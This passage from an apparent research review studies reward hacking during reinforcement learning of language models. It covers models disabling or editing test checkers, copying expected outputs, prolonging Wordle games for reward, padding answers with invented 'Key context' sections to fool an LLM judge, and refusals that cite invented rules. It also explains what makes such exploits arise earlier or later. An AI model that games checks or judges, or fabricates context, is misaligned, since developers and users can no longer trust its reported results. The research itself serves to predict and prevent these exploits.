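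The fine-tuning data may also influence which exploit a policy adopts. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the check, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, always changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Reinforcement learning on the puzzles then made the models cheat more on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested them on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming tasks, and counted how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. A language model labelled the cheats, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially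 with people's.

The models also used a different exploit on HumanEval, copying expected outputs into their code instead of altering the checker. An audit for this exploit would have found little in the original models or in Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning. Developers who train in several environments in sequence therefore need a new audit before each stage.

Contaminated data does not always lead to exploitation. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, never learned to tamper. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used Countdown-Code with demonstrations, 10% of which cheated. Rewarding only the test result quickly produced the exploit, but adding a reward learned from the demonstrations led to very little cheating.

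### One starting policy, many onsets

Deng and colleagues measured how much onset depends on the training recipe, which includes the learning rate, the number of responses per problem and the order of the problems. They trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems, in 325 runs covering 33 recipes.

Each run had one of two loopholes. In 305 runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but did not show the function, so a policy could write its own version that accepted anything. In the other 20, a solution only had to pass the examples printed in the prompt, so a policy could copy the expected outputs into its code. Passing the weak check earned the same reward as solving the problem. Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploited the loophole, a much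 higher threshold than the rise of five percentage points that Lyu and colleagues used.

A policy that exploited the loophole more often before training could reach onset much later than one that rarely did. The step at which the same starting policy reached onset also varied widely between recipes, and it varied between repeated runs of one recipe. Deng and colleagues concluded that the starting rate alone can't predict onset, and built a simulator, SimHack, to predict it from the whole recipe.

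For every problem, SimHack tracks the probability that a response is correct, exploits the loophole, or does neither. Each simulated step draws responses to the scheduled problems from these probabilities and computes each response's advantage within its group, as GRPO does. It then uses the advantages to update the log-odds of correct and exploiting responses on all the problems, including those not in the current step. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

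change in log-odds = learning rate × (A · Δ + b)

where Δ is how far the log-odds have already moved from their starting value. A and b depend on the responses drawn in that step and on parameters fitted to real runs. The b term allows an exploit on one problem to make exploits more likely on another problem where the policy has never produced one. A count of exploits on the second problem would miss this.

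Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller policy, all with one recipe, and used it to predict onsets for the larger policy under eight recipes. They ran each recipe ten times and compared two predictions of the median onset of five of those runs, one from 100 simulated runs and one from the other five real runs.

| Recipe | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
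| Random order, first seed | 13% | 17% |
| Random order, second seed | 14% | 28% |
| Most often exploited problems first | 8% | 27% |
| Most often exploited problems last | 18% | 45% |
| Easiest problems first | 10% | 9% |
| 32 responses per problem instead of 16 | 19% | 40% |
| 64 responses per problem | 8% | 22% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

Deng and colleagues set the onset of runs that never reach it to the last step, so the zeros probably mean that no run with the lower learning rate reached onset, real or simulated. Without that recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%. The simulator could beat real training because it draws on 100 runs, while a median of five is noisy. Predictions from five real runs of a recipe typically missed the median onset of five more by about a quarter, so the second column also measures how unpredictable onset is.

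More responses per problem brought onset forward. Deng and colleagues explain that a rare exploit has more chances to appear, but GRPO's normalisation adds to the effect. Suppose an exploit has a small probability p and every other response in its group of G fails. A group contains the exploit with a probability of about pG. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the multiplier on the update is then √(G−1)/G, so the average push towards the exploit is about

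p · √(G−1)

Going from 16 to 64 responses per problem doubles this push. Sampling four times as many problems at 16 responses each would make it steadier but no larger. Lyu and colleagues always used 256 responses per step, which left open how extra samples affect the result. The comparison here partly answers that question, because the effect should depend on whether the developer adds more responses per problem or more problems.

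Starting with the easiest problems, a common choice, also led to earlier onset of the exploit than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit. The expected-advantage formula predicts the same. Hard problems may also raise the propensity to exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text games and found that most of the already trained models they tested used the loopholes more often as the games got harder.

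Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four hand-designed orders for the training data, then trained with them. The exploit's onset came 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders, and before onset the policies solved slightly more problems honestly. The starting policy, the problems and the loophole were the same, so reordering the data alone can nearly double the time an exploit takes to dominate.

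### How this fits with exposure

The experiments by Lyu and colleagues might seem to contradict this, because exposure there predicted the first exploit in every one of the 12 main runs with exploitation. Their timing formula shows why both results can hold. It is roughly

onset step = K / exposure

with K at about 280 for their recipe. Two patterns in the same run share the same K, so exposure alone decides which comes first. Runs with different recipes have different values of K. A policy with an exposure of 2 and a K of 100 reaches onset at step 50, ahead of a policy with an exposure of 4 and a K of 280, which reaches it at step 70.

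Lyu and colleagues saw an extreme version of this when they moved the same seeded policies from hard problems to easy ones and exploitation disappeared.

Deng and colleagues gave each run a single loophole, so SimHack can estimate when exploitation will take over, but not which of several exploits will do so. It also needs data from earlier runs in the same environment, so it can't predict an exploit that none of those runs contained. Exposure needs no earlier runs, but it needs a list of suspect patterns.

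One observation by Deng and colleagues counts against ranking by starting frequency. In the runs where a policy could copy outputs from the prompt, most of the early solutions that passed only the examples were ordinary faulty programs, and clear copying was much rarer. Faulty programs were earning most of the undeserved rewards at the start, so a ranking by exposure would have put them first, yet copying came to dominate. Copying probably also took over because the judge accepts it more often, since a faulty program passes the examples only sometimes and a copied answer nearly always does. Faulty programs also differ from problem to problem, which makes them harder to learn than the habit of copying.

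### Exploits that never appeared, or never came back

Training does not always bring an exploit within a policy's reach, and several developers of test environments have found reward hacking hard to produce. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of flawed checker. The exploits range from inserting a particular string in a comment to tricks that strong open models find difficult. EleutherAI trained Qwen3 policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the hyperparameters, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts. The policies learned to exploit the checkers very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, measured exploitation rose about a fifth as fast as the reward, and many of the apparent exploits were faulty attempts to solve the problem.

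EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each exploited about 35% of the problems. Without the request, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited about 25%, and Qwen3-32B fewer than 5%. The two models had similar ability to exploit, but fine-tuning changed the propensity of only GPT-OSS-20B. EleutherAI suspects that this difference explains why the Qwen3 policies learned so slowly in reinforcement learning. If so, reachability also depends on how readily a model generalizes exploiting from one problem to the next, which can't be measured by counting exploits in the starting policy's outputs.

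It isn't a fixed trait of the Qwen3 family, though. Qwen3-8B learned to tamper in Countdown-Code after fine-tuning on data with 1.2% cheats, and the Qwen3 policies in the LeetCode experiments exploited their loopholes without such seeding. The kind of loophole and the model's earlier training data seem to matter at least as much as the family.

The Wordle experiments in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* are a harder case, because the exploit was available and well rewarded. In Wordle, a player guesses a hidden word and coloured tiles show which letters are right. The policy received reward for coloured tiles, and in some runs this reward added up over turns, so it could get more by prolonging the game than by solving it. Under the most exploitable version of the reward, a policy that collected tiles got about 3.3 per game and one that solved the word quickly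 got about 2.1. In 200 games sampled before training, longer games already received more reward.

Training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on this reward produced the exploit only briefly. The average game lengthened to six turns around the 80th group of games, then fell back to 3.75 turns by the end of training at the 100th. A seventh and last attempt without a KL penalty also failed. An exploit can therefore fail to last even when it is frequent enough to sample and well enough rewarded. But each of these runs covered only about 100 groups of games with one random seed, while Lyu and colleagues used 9,600 groups per run, so a longer run might have ended differently.

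Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, reports an exploit that appeared in one of 16 runs. The runs combined four models with four reward mixtures, and GPT-4o judged the answers to factual questions. Qwen3-4B, trained only on those questions, showed no change for about 400 steps. The judge's acceptance rate on SimpleQA, a separate question set, then jumped from about 5% to about 95%. On a sample of 150 questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% of the responses contained the correct answer. The policy had learned to write answers with headings, bold text and invented "Key context" sections.

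Every model in the sweep could have used this bias. Su had GPT-4o add the same kind of formatting, without changing the content, to answers from the models that had not exploited the bias, and the judge's acceptance rate rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. Headings already appeared in up to 22% of answers in the other runs. The covariance rule predicts that such a feature will shift early and steadily, yet even the one policy that exploited it showed no change in accepted answers for 400 steps.

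The delay may be due to the small advantage that formatting gives. On HotpotQA, which supplied the training questions, formatting raised the judge's acceptance rate for the untrained model's answers from 24% to 31%, or to 36% when GPT-5 did the formatting. Under the expected-advantage formula, a formatted answer therefore has an advantage of 0.17 to 0.28, compared with 1.69 for a string that the judge accepts 90% of the time on hard problems. An advantage that small could take hundreds of steps to have a visible effect, and whether it did so before a run ended would depend largely on chance.

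Su hasn't seen the exploit again in many later runs. But Su had replaced the judge's long prompt with a five-line one that asks for a single word, so those runs tested a different judge. A few more seeds with the old prompt would show whether the exploit recurs in the original setting.

### Whether reinforcement learning only reweights

Lyu and colleagues cite Yue and co-workers (2025) for the disputed view that reinforcement learning on checkable rewards mostly reweights outputs the base model already samples. If that is right, an audit of the starting policy should be nearly enough to show what training can reach. Lyu and colleagues' own unseeded policy fits this view. In a run against the judge they knew from earlier work to be the most exploitable, it wrote only five judge-fooling answers in 76,800 responses and never began to exploit the judge.

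"Reweighting" can mean two things, however. In the formula for the best policy, every result of training is a reweighted version of the starting policy, even the refusals with invented rules, so in this sense the claim is true of any outcome. In the stronger sense, a modest number of samples from the starting policy would already include the kind of response that the trained policy writes.

Whether the stronger claim holds depends on what counts as the same kind of response. When the larger of Haosen Wang's policies began to exploit its judge, it was 13.5 to 15.8 nats from its starting point. An importance-sampling rule of thumb implies that covering its outputs would take roughly 700,000 to 7 million samples per problem from the starting policy. Yet its exploits were ordinary wrong answers, which the starting policy already wrote often.

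The results from Countdown-Code and the reasoning judges are harder to fit into the stronger claim. In Countdown-Code, models that learned to disable a checker in one environment later copied outputs in another, where they had seldom done so before. Reinforcement learning did not reward copying, so the increase can't have come from sampling and reinforcing that behaviour. It looks more like a general habit that spread. With the reasoning judges, the invented rules may be new combinations of parts that the starting policy already wrote separately. If so, training reweighted the parts, but the starting policy effectively never combined them.

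### When the claim becomes true by definition

The explanation predicts nothing if "reachable" means only that the policy ended up producing the exploit. Counting any exploit at a finite KL divergence as reachable has the same problem, because a language model gives every string a probability above zero, so every exploit would qualify.

Because reachability changes during training, it is tempting to judge it in hindsight. Suppose a pattern with a starting exposure of 0.01 takes over at step 800. Someone defending the explanation could say that the pattern became reachable at step 700, but they could say the same kind of thing about any exploit at any step.

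Analysts also have latitude in how they describe the exploit. The policy in Su's run used headings, which were common, and invented "Key context" sections, which were less so. "Answers with some structure" were easy to reach from the start, but one particular template might have appeared in almost no responses. An analyst who chooses the description after the run can therefore conclude either that the exploit was easy to reach or that it was not.

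The claim can be tested only if the researcher fixes the feature, the policy, the recipe, the number of steps and the threshold in advance. For the runs by Lyu and colleagues, one testable version is that no pattern with a starting exposure below 1.92 will be the first to reach onset within 300 steps, which a single run could refute. The reverse claim, that exploitation follows whenever some pattern exceeds the threshold, has already failed on the easy problems and in one run with a held-out judge.

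Measuring again during training is valid under the same conditions. A team can measure every pattern at step 100 and record which one it expects to lead by step 200. Beigi and co-workers took a similar approach, using a model's answers about loopholes at one checkpoint to predict its cheating 20 steps later.

Such predictions are more reliable over shorter windows, but less informative. A forecast one step ahead is almost always right because a policy's next responses closely resemble its last ones, but it leaves developers no time to act. A forecast for the whole run leaves them the most time, but it fails when training builds an exploit by combining simpler behaviors.

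An auditor can reduce that risk by testing the parts of an exploit separately. For the refusal strategy, the auditor would have the judge score a bare refusal, a refusal that includes self-praise, and a refusal that cites an invented rule, alongside honest answers to the same prompts. If each version scores higher than the one before, and the starting policy sometimes writes the first, training has a path to the last one even if the complete exploit never appears in the audit.
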